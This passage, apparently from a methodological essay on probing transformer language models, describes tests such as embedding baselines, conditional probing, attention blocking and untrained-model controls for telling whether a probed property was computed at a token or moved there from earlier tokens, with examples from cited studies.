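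They also tested whether the model could bring the information together itself, by stopping the reasoning at various points and adding text that made the model answer at once. On MMLU-Redux, both this method and the probe predicted the final answer early in the reasoning, well before another model could infer it from the text. When the two disagreed near the start, the forced answer was right more often. The model's own attention has to carry whatever it needs to the last token, so the model can gather the information when prompted to answer. But the added text creates both that last token and the need to answer, so the test does not show that the model had already put the answer together at any token while it was still reasoning.

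The 31.85% at single tokens could therefore occur even if the model had computed its answer early, because the answer could be at positions or in directions that the linear probe missed. The model could also have only scattered pieces of information when the probe reaches 87.98%, if the probe combines them into an answer before the model does.

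## Tests that separate moved information from computed information

A rising accuracy curve at a single token has three possible explanations: attention brought over the words themselves (word cues), attention copied a result from an earlier token (a copied result), or the model combined the pieces at the probed token (a local result). Seven tests help distinguish them. No single test is conclusive, and most can fail in a way that looks like a finding.

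### A grid of positions and layers

The most direct check is to train a separate probe at every position and every layer. If a probe can read the property at an earlier token in a shallower layer, the later rise in probe accuracy at the last token is no evidence that the model computed the property there.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, made such a grid with activation patching instead of probes. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They then replaced the model's states with states from runs on another image and question, chosen so that the model's answer would reveal what the new state contained. If it contained a choice of panel, the model would answer with the letter in that panel of its own image,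 and if it contained the finished answer, the model would repeat the other run's letter.

The choice of panel appeared weakly at the word for the shape in layers 16 to 20, and then at the colon before the answer in layers 23 to 29. From layer 30, the colon held the answer letter. To test whether the colon received the choice from the shape word, Gandikota and colleagues let 16 attention heads at the colon read from the other run, one token at a time. The other run's choice transferred in 47.3% of cases when the heads read only the shape word, in 9.9% when they read only the question mark after it, and in at most 0.2% when they read any other single token. A probe for the chosen panel would probably succeed at the colon from layer 23, but it would be reading a copied result.

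A grid cannot order events within a layer. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, for example, all five probed positions become accurate in the same layer. A grid with no accurate cells can also mislead, because each probe reads only one state. If several words each give a weak cue, a probe on all of them together may succeed even if every cell has low accuracy. Cells are also hard to align in long texts. Boppana and colleagues plotted accuracy by relative position in the response, so each cell covers many different words.

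Some low cells in the grid result from how the probe was trained. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) compares next-token probes on an ordinary model and one with a modified attention layer. In layers 8 to 28 of the ordinary model, a few numbers in each state are far larger than the rest, and the probes there did worse than a uniform guess. Rescaling every number to a common range removed most of the gap, even though it doesn't change what a linear probe can express. Without rescaling, a dip in the grid may result from the probe's training rather than from the model.

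### The words without the model

If the pooled embedding baseline does as well as the probe at the last token, word cues are enough to explain the curve. If it does much worse, word cues are probably not enough, but the result could still have been either copied from earlier tokens or computed at the last token.

With embeddings x(1) to x(n), the averaged version of the baseline uses the score w · (1/n) Σᵢ x(i), and the concatenated version uses Σᵢ w(i) · x(i). The concatenated version has separate weights for each position, so it can use word order, which the average loses, but neither version can check whether a city matches a country.

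*Decoding Probing* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the last token of GPT-2 XL with an average of GloVe vectors, which are fixed word vectors from an older method. It used 67 tasks from BLiMP, each with 1,000 pairs of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. The paper dropped the 26 tasks on which GloVe reached an F1 score above 0.9 (F1 combines two kinds of error, and 1 is perfect). A rising curve on those tasks would have been weak evidence about grammar in GPT-2. On the other 41, scores at the last token rose over the first third of the layers. The cut-off is generous, though, since a task on which GloVe scored 0.85 would stay in.

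The GloVe baseline also needs checking. He and colleagues illustrate ellipsis with the pair "one important book … a few" and "one book … a few important". Both sentences contain the same words, so an average of their word vectors should perform at chance on them, yet GloVe did well on ellipsis overall. Other ellipsis pairs may differ in their words, or the way the sentences were split may have preserved some information about word order, for instance by leaving the full stop attached to the last word.

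*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) sets a stricter rule for one of its datasets. A probe on the model's states must score at least 10 percentage points higher than a classifier that uses only weighted word counts. But word counts may be too weak a baseline, because embeddings also capture similarities between words. A probe on embeddings can therefore score a word that never occurred in its training data, unlike a classifier based on word counts.

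Such baselines matter at the last token because information about the earlier words does reach it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trains linear probes to identify a sentence's subject, verb and object from a single representation, such as a language model's last-layer state at the full stop. It reports high accuracy across the models it tests.

Concatenating twelve tokens with 4,096 numbers each gives the probe 49,152 inputs. With fewer training examples than inputs, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones, and then do badly on new texts. The baseline would then be too low, and the model would appear to have computed more than it did. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) had this problem with only three positions, which gave 10,752 inputs for about 2,000 examples. It reduced the inputs to the 128 directions with the largest variance,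 which kept 52.7% of the variance at layer 22. This limits overfitting, but it may discard the information the probe needs.

### What a state adds to a baseline

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's score can give the wrong answer. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical state that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word alone does not determine it. Most words have one usual part of speech, so this state would score worse than the word's embedding, even though the state holds information that the embedding lacks.

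Their remedy is to give the baseline to both probes. For a baseline B and a state φ(X), the measure is

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

where the square brackets join two lists of numbers, 0 is a list of zeros as long as the state, and Perf is the score on held-out data. If Perf is the negative log loss, the difference estimates

H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, φ(X))

where H is the uncertainty about the property Y that remains for the best probe of the chosen kind. The state only has to supply what the baseline lacks.

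Hewitt and colleagues applied this to ELMo, an older language model with two recurrent layers. By plain subtraction, the first layer held 0.20 bits more information about parts of speech than the embedding, and the second held 0.16 bits more. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent drop between the layers. In RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, the later layers seemed to lose information about parts of speech, but they lost only what was already in the word's embedding. Conditioning did not change the overall pattern for sentiment or for the names of people and places. A curve that falls after its peak may therefore show that the model is losing its copy of the word while keeping what it computed from the context.

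The baseline determines what the test can show. Hewitt and colleagues conditioned on the embeddings of the words they probed. At a final full stop, that embedding is identical in every text, so conditioning on it changes nothing. The average of the embeddings across the text is a better baseline there. A gain over it shows that the list of words does not fully explain the result, but the extra information could be word order that attention moved.

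To separate a copied result from a local one, B should contain the states of all tokens one layer below. If the last token adds nothing to them, the property was already readable and attention only moved it. This extension comes close to testing whether a feature meets the definition of computed, but it also brings back the problem of wide inputs. The first probe can overfit to the numbers in φ(X), which the second probe replaces with zeros, so the measured gain may be too small. Replacing the zeros with states from randomly chosen other texts would give both probes the same number of inputs.

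### Probing again after blocking attention

One can also block the last token from attending to a suspected source, run the model and probe again. If accuracy falls sharply, the information was coming from that source. This does not show whether the source supplied the finished result or one of the pieces needed to compute it.

A second version stops the last token from attending to any other token from a chosen layer onwards. Anything a probe reads at the last token in later layers must then come from information that was already there. If probe accuracy keeps rising, the model is computing at that token. Yan's test of addition without attention from layer 17 onwards was similar, but it checked the model's answer instead of a probe's. The context-aware mean ablation used in other arithmetic experiments goes further, because it also stops the earlier tokens from combining the numbers.

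In *From Drop-off to Recovery*, Wu, Kim and Akata (2026) gave images to models built on the language model Vicuna-7B and trained a probe at each layer to label every image patch, for example as "ceiling" or "sky". The labels became less accurate when a small network converted the patches into input for the language model, then improved again over the language model's layers. They then took images in which the model typically confused two classes, blocked attention at every layer to all patches with one of the two labels, and applied the probes again. Hiding the patches wrongly labelled "sky" made the errors disappear at earlier layers, while hiding the correctly labelled "ceiling" patches made the labels worse. Part of the improvement therefore depends on information from other patches, at least in images chosen for such confusions.

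The probes were trained on the unblocked model and reused on the blocked one, which keeps the readings comparable. But if accuracy drops, the information may still be there in a direction that the old probes don't use. Training new probes on the blocked states would show whether it is still there, so it is worth using both old and new probes.

Blocking may also push a model outside the range of states in which it normally works. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) hides tokens from image models in only the first half of the layers. Hiding them in more layers distorted the output and made performance fall too steeply, while hiding them in fewer had too little effect. It helps to compare the result with an equally large but irrelevant block. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked their 16 heads from reading the text, the model kept its answer in 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8%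 when they blocked 16 random heads from the same layers.

If blocking has no effect, the information may have taken another route. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* finds that the middle pieces of a split word carry information about the first piece to the last. Corrupting all the middle pieces of a five-piece word at once did 1.6 times as much damage as the total from corrupting each one separately. Each piece can partly make up for the loss of another, so blocking one route at a time underestimates how much each route contributes.

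### Before attention, after attention and after the MLP

A linear probe can be applied at three points in each layer for a given token: to h before attention, to h + a after attention, and to h + a + f after the MLP. If the probe fails at the first two points and succeeds at the third, the MLP made the property readable using only information already at that token. If accuracy rises after attention, the cause is ambiguous, as it was for truth at the full stop, because attention can either move a result from another token or do the matching itself.

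Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, give a clear example of a local result. They trained small transformers on strings of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. The prompt named five functions, and the model wrote out the string after each one. Each function replaced every symbol with another according to a fixed table. They applied the model's own output layer to the states after each attention and MLP sublayer. In a 12-layer model, accuracy rose sharply after the last few MLPs and rarely after attention. In a one-layer model, it rose only after the MLP. That model's attention focused on the name of the current function and the symbol to replace.

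Attention therefore seems to bring the two pieces together, and the MLP looks up the result. A linear probe could not read the result from the sum of the pieces. Suppose one function leaves a and b unchanged and another swaps them. The result is a when the first function is applied to a or the second to b, and it is b in the other two cases. This is the same pattern as the two cities and two countries, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right.

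The output layer is a limited probe, however, because it can detect an answer only in the form the model uses for output. An MLP that merely converted a readable answer into that form would cause the same jump. In Venkatesh (2026), *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, the output layer and a trained linear probe give opposite results on a task that involves counting how often a word such as "apple" appears in a list. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 when the word appears ten times. Read through the output layer, the leading number at layer 14 is 12 before and after attention and 8 after the MLP, so the MLP seems to write the wrong answer. The leading number on entering the layer is also 12 for every other list length tested, from 7 to 15, as though the state did not contain the count. But a linear regression trained on the states at that layer predicts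 the count almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average).

R² was −0.17 at the embeddings and above 0.99 from layer 1. Venkatesh concludes that the count emerges during the model's computation, but the first figure follows from the design. The probe read the last token, which is the same in all 13 prompts, and Venkatesh tested each prompt with a regression trained on the other 12. With identical inputs, the regression can only predict the average of those 12 counts. Each error is then 13/12 of the distance from the overall average, which gives

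R² = 1 − (13/12)² = −0.17

The high value at layer 1 does not require counting either. If one attention head spreads its weight evenly over n apples and, say, 40 other tokens, the apples' share of the weight is n/(n + 40). For lists of 3 to 15 apples, this share is almost linear in n (R² = 0.995). The average of the input embeddings would probably predict the count about as well, so the count may be moved information under the definition used here.

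Removing a sublayer can test what it contributes, but the method of removal affects the result. When Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP in the 3-billion-parameter Llama with its average over lists of different words, the model gave the right answer for 8, 9 and 11 apples. When the output was replaced with zeros, the model was right only for 8.

### Moving the source farther away

He et al. found that GPT-2 XL needed more layers for sentences with a deeper grammatical structure relative to their length (r = 0.58). They probed only the last token, so part of the delay could come from moving information there from the deciding words. One can test this by changing the distance between the deciding words and the probed token, keeping everything else as similar as possible, and seeing whether the rise in probe accuracy shifts to different layers.

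*Inside the LLM Word Factory* artificially splits words that Llama2-7B normally reads as one token, such as "table". A split is good if the state at the last piece closely matches the state for the whole word by layer 30. The table gives the first layer at which patching the last piece's state from a good split into a bad one closes 80% of the gap between them.

| Pieces in the word | Piece that differs | Steps to the last piece | Layer reached |
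|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | first | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | middle | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | first | 2 | 5 |

In three-piece words, one more step takes two more layers. At the same distance, one more piece takes one more layer. The number of layers does not keep growing at this rate, since six-piece words that differ in the first piece need only layer 6. Each middle piece passes information on during a window of two or three layers, and the window moves about one layer deeper with each position.

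A shift with distance does not rule out computation at the probed token, because a result computed there can appear late if its inputs arrive late. In two-piece words that share the last piece, transferring the attention output of layer 1 closes 53% of the gap. In words that share the first piece, it closes 1%, while transferring the MLP output closes 53%. The last position therefore receives information about the first piece and combines it with its own piece. The distance test shows how much of the depth is due to moving information between positions.

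The absence of a shift proves little, because attention can reach any earlier token in one step. Adding words between the source and the probed token also changes the text and gives the model more positions at which to process it. The delay differs between models, so a delay measured in one can't be assumed to hold in others. GPT-2 XL, which adds position vectors to its embeddings, needs layer 7 for two pieces and layer 14 for three.

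### The same probe on an untrained model

An untrained model has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. Its attention is usually spread fairly evenly over the earlier tokens, so the last token receives an average of their embeddings, scrambled by the random weights. If a probe does as well on the untrained model as on the trained one, the curve is not evidence that the model learned anything. An untrained Llama might well pass the counting test, since an even average already contains the share of apples.

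A probe can succeed on an untrained model even when word cues are not enough, because random MLP units also respond to combinations of inputs. With enough of these units, a linear probe could separate the four statements about Paris and Rome, although it would fail on cities that were not in the probe's training data. Failure on an untrained model does not prove that the trained model computes the property either, because the trained model may only have learned to attend to the right words.

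*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* applies the same probes to a model at successive points in its training. Moral distinctions became readable about 4,000 training steps apart in two sets of sentences, one ordinary and one built to require combining words. This gap suggests that one of the sets required the model to learn something beyond the individual words, but it doesn't show at which token the model uses what it learned.

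### Readable but apparently unused

All seven tests concern where a property becomes readable, but the model may not use the property, as the counting study suggests. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied this problem on a task where the correct method is known. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on balanced brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. It does not need to know the depth, which is the number of open brackets.

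A probe could still read depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between its prediction and the true value. Removing the probe's depth direction from the residual stream caused no loss of accuracy in harder versions of the task. But when Sharma and colleagues blocked attention to the matching open bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random block.

The models may still use depth and distance, since a property can seem unused if the experiment removes it too late. The probes read the output of the last layer. If the removal took place there too, it came after attention had found the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys in the second layer, the attention weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. These interventions were large, covering 8 to 32 of the model's 64 dimensions, but they suggest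 that attention uses some of the same information.

A related experiment on matching verbs to their subjects also shows that blocking one route can give a misleading result. In three of four models, blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth model had already moved part of the information in the first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when this attention was blocked in both layers.

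### One curve, three sets of controls

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that a probe at the final token of a 30-layer model has an accuracy of 50% at layer 0, 60% at layer 14 and 90% at layer 18. The same curve could come with any of these three sets of results:

| Control (all numbers invented) | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged input embeddings | 89% | 56% | 56% |
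| Best single earlier token, layer 14 | 71% | 91% | 58% |
| All earlier tokens together, layer 14 | 90% | 92% | 60% |
| Gain from adding the final token's layer-18 state to the averaged embeddings | 1 point | 35 points | 35 points |
| Gain from adding it to all earlier tokens at layer 14 | 0 points | 0 points | 31 points |
| Final token at layer 18, cut off from the others after layer 14 | 62% | 61% | 88% |
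| Final token of an untrained model | 84% | 52% | 53% |

In set A, the words alone predict the label almost as well as the model's states do. No single token predicts it with more than 71% accuracy, so the cues are spread over several words. The layer-by-layer accuracy curve shows when these cues reach the final token.

In set B, the words alone are not enough to predict the result, so the model has probably computed it. But a probe can already read the result at an earlier token by layer 14. Blocking the final token's attention to earlier tokens stops probe accuracy from rising at the final token, which is consistent with the result being copied there. A study that used only the embedding baseline would have wrongly placed the computation at the final token.

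Only set C supports the conclusion that the model computed the property at the final token. At layer 14, probes cannot read the property from the earlier tokens, even together, yet accuracy at the final token still rises to 88% when no more information can reach it from other tokens. The final token must already have held the necessary information by layer 14, and the model combined it over the next four layers.

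Real results will often be mixed. If the averaged embeddings reached 75% in set C, word cues could explain much of the curve. The gain from conditional probing would then measure the model's contribution better than the full rise from 50% to 90%.

The next table lists the expected result of each test under each explanation, assuming the probes train well and the interventions do not disrupt the model.

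| Test | Word cues | Copied result | Local result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of positions and layers | Readable at the deciding words from the start, or only from several words together | Readable at an earlier token first | Not readable at any earlier token first |
| Pooled embedding baseline | About as accurate as the probed token | Much less accurate | Much less accurate |
| Conditional probing | Little gain over the embeddings | Gain over the embeddings, little over the earlier states | Gain over both |
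| Cutting off the probed token partway through the rise | Accuracy stops rising | Accuracy stops rising | Accuracy keeps rising if the pieces have arrived |
| Readings within a layer | Rise after attention | Rise after attention | Rise after the MLP, or after attention if its weights do the matching |
| Greater distance from the source | Rise may come later | Rise may come later at the probed token, but not at the earlier one | Rise may come later because the pieces do |
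| Untrained model | Often well above chance | Usually near chance on new words | Usually near chance on new words |
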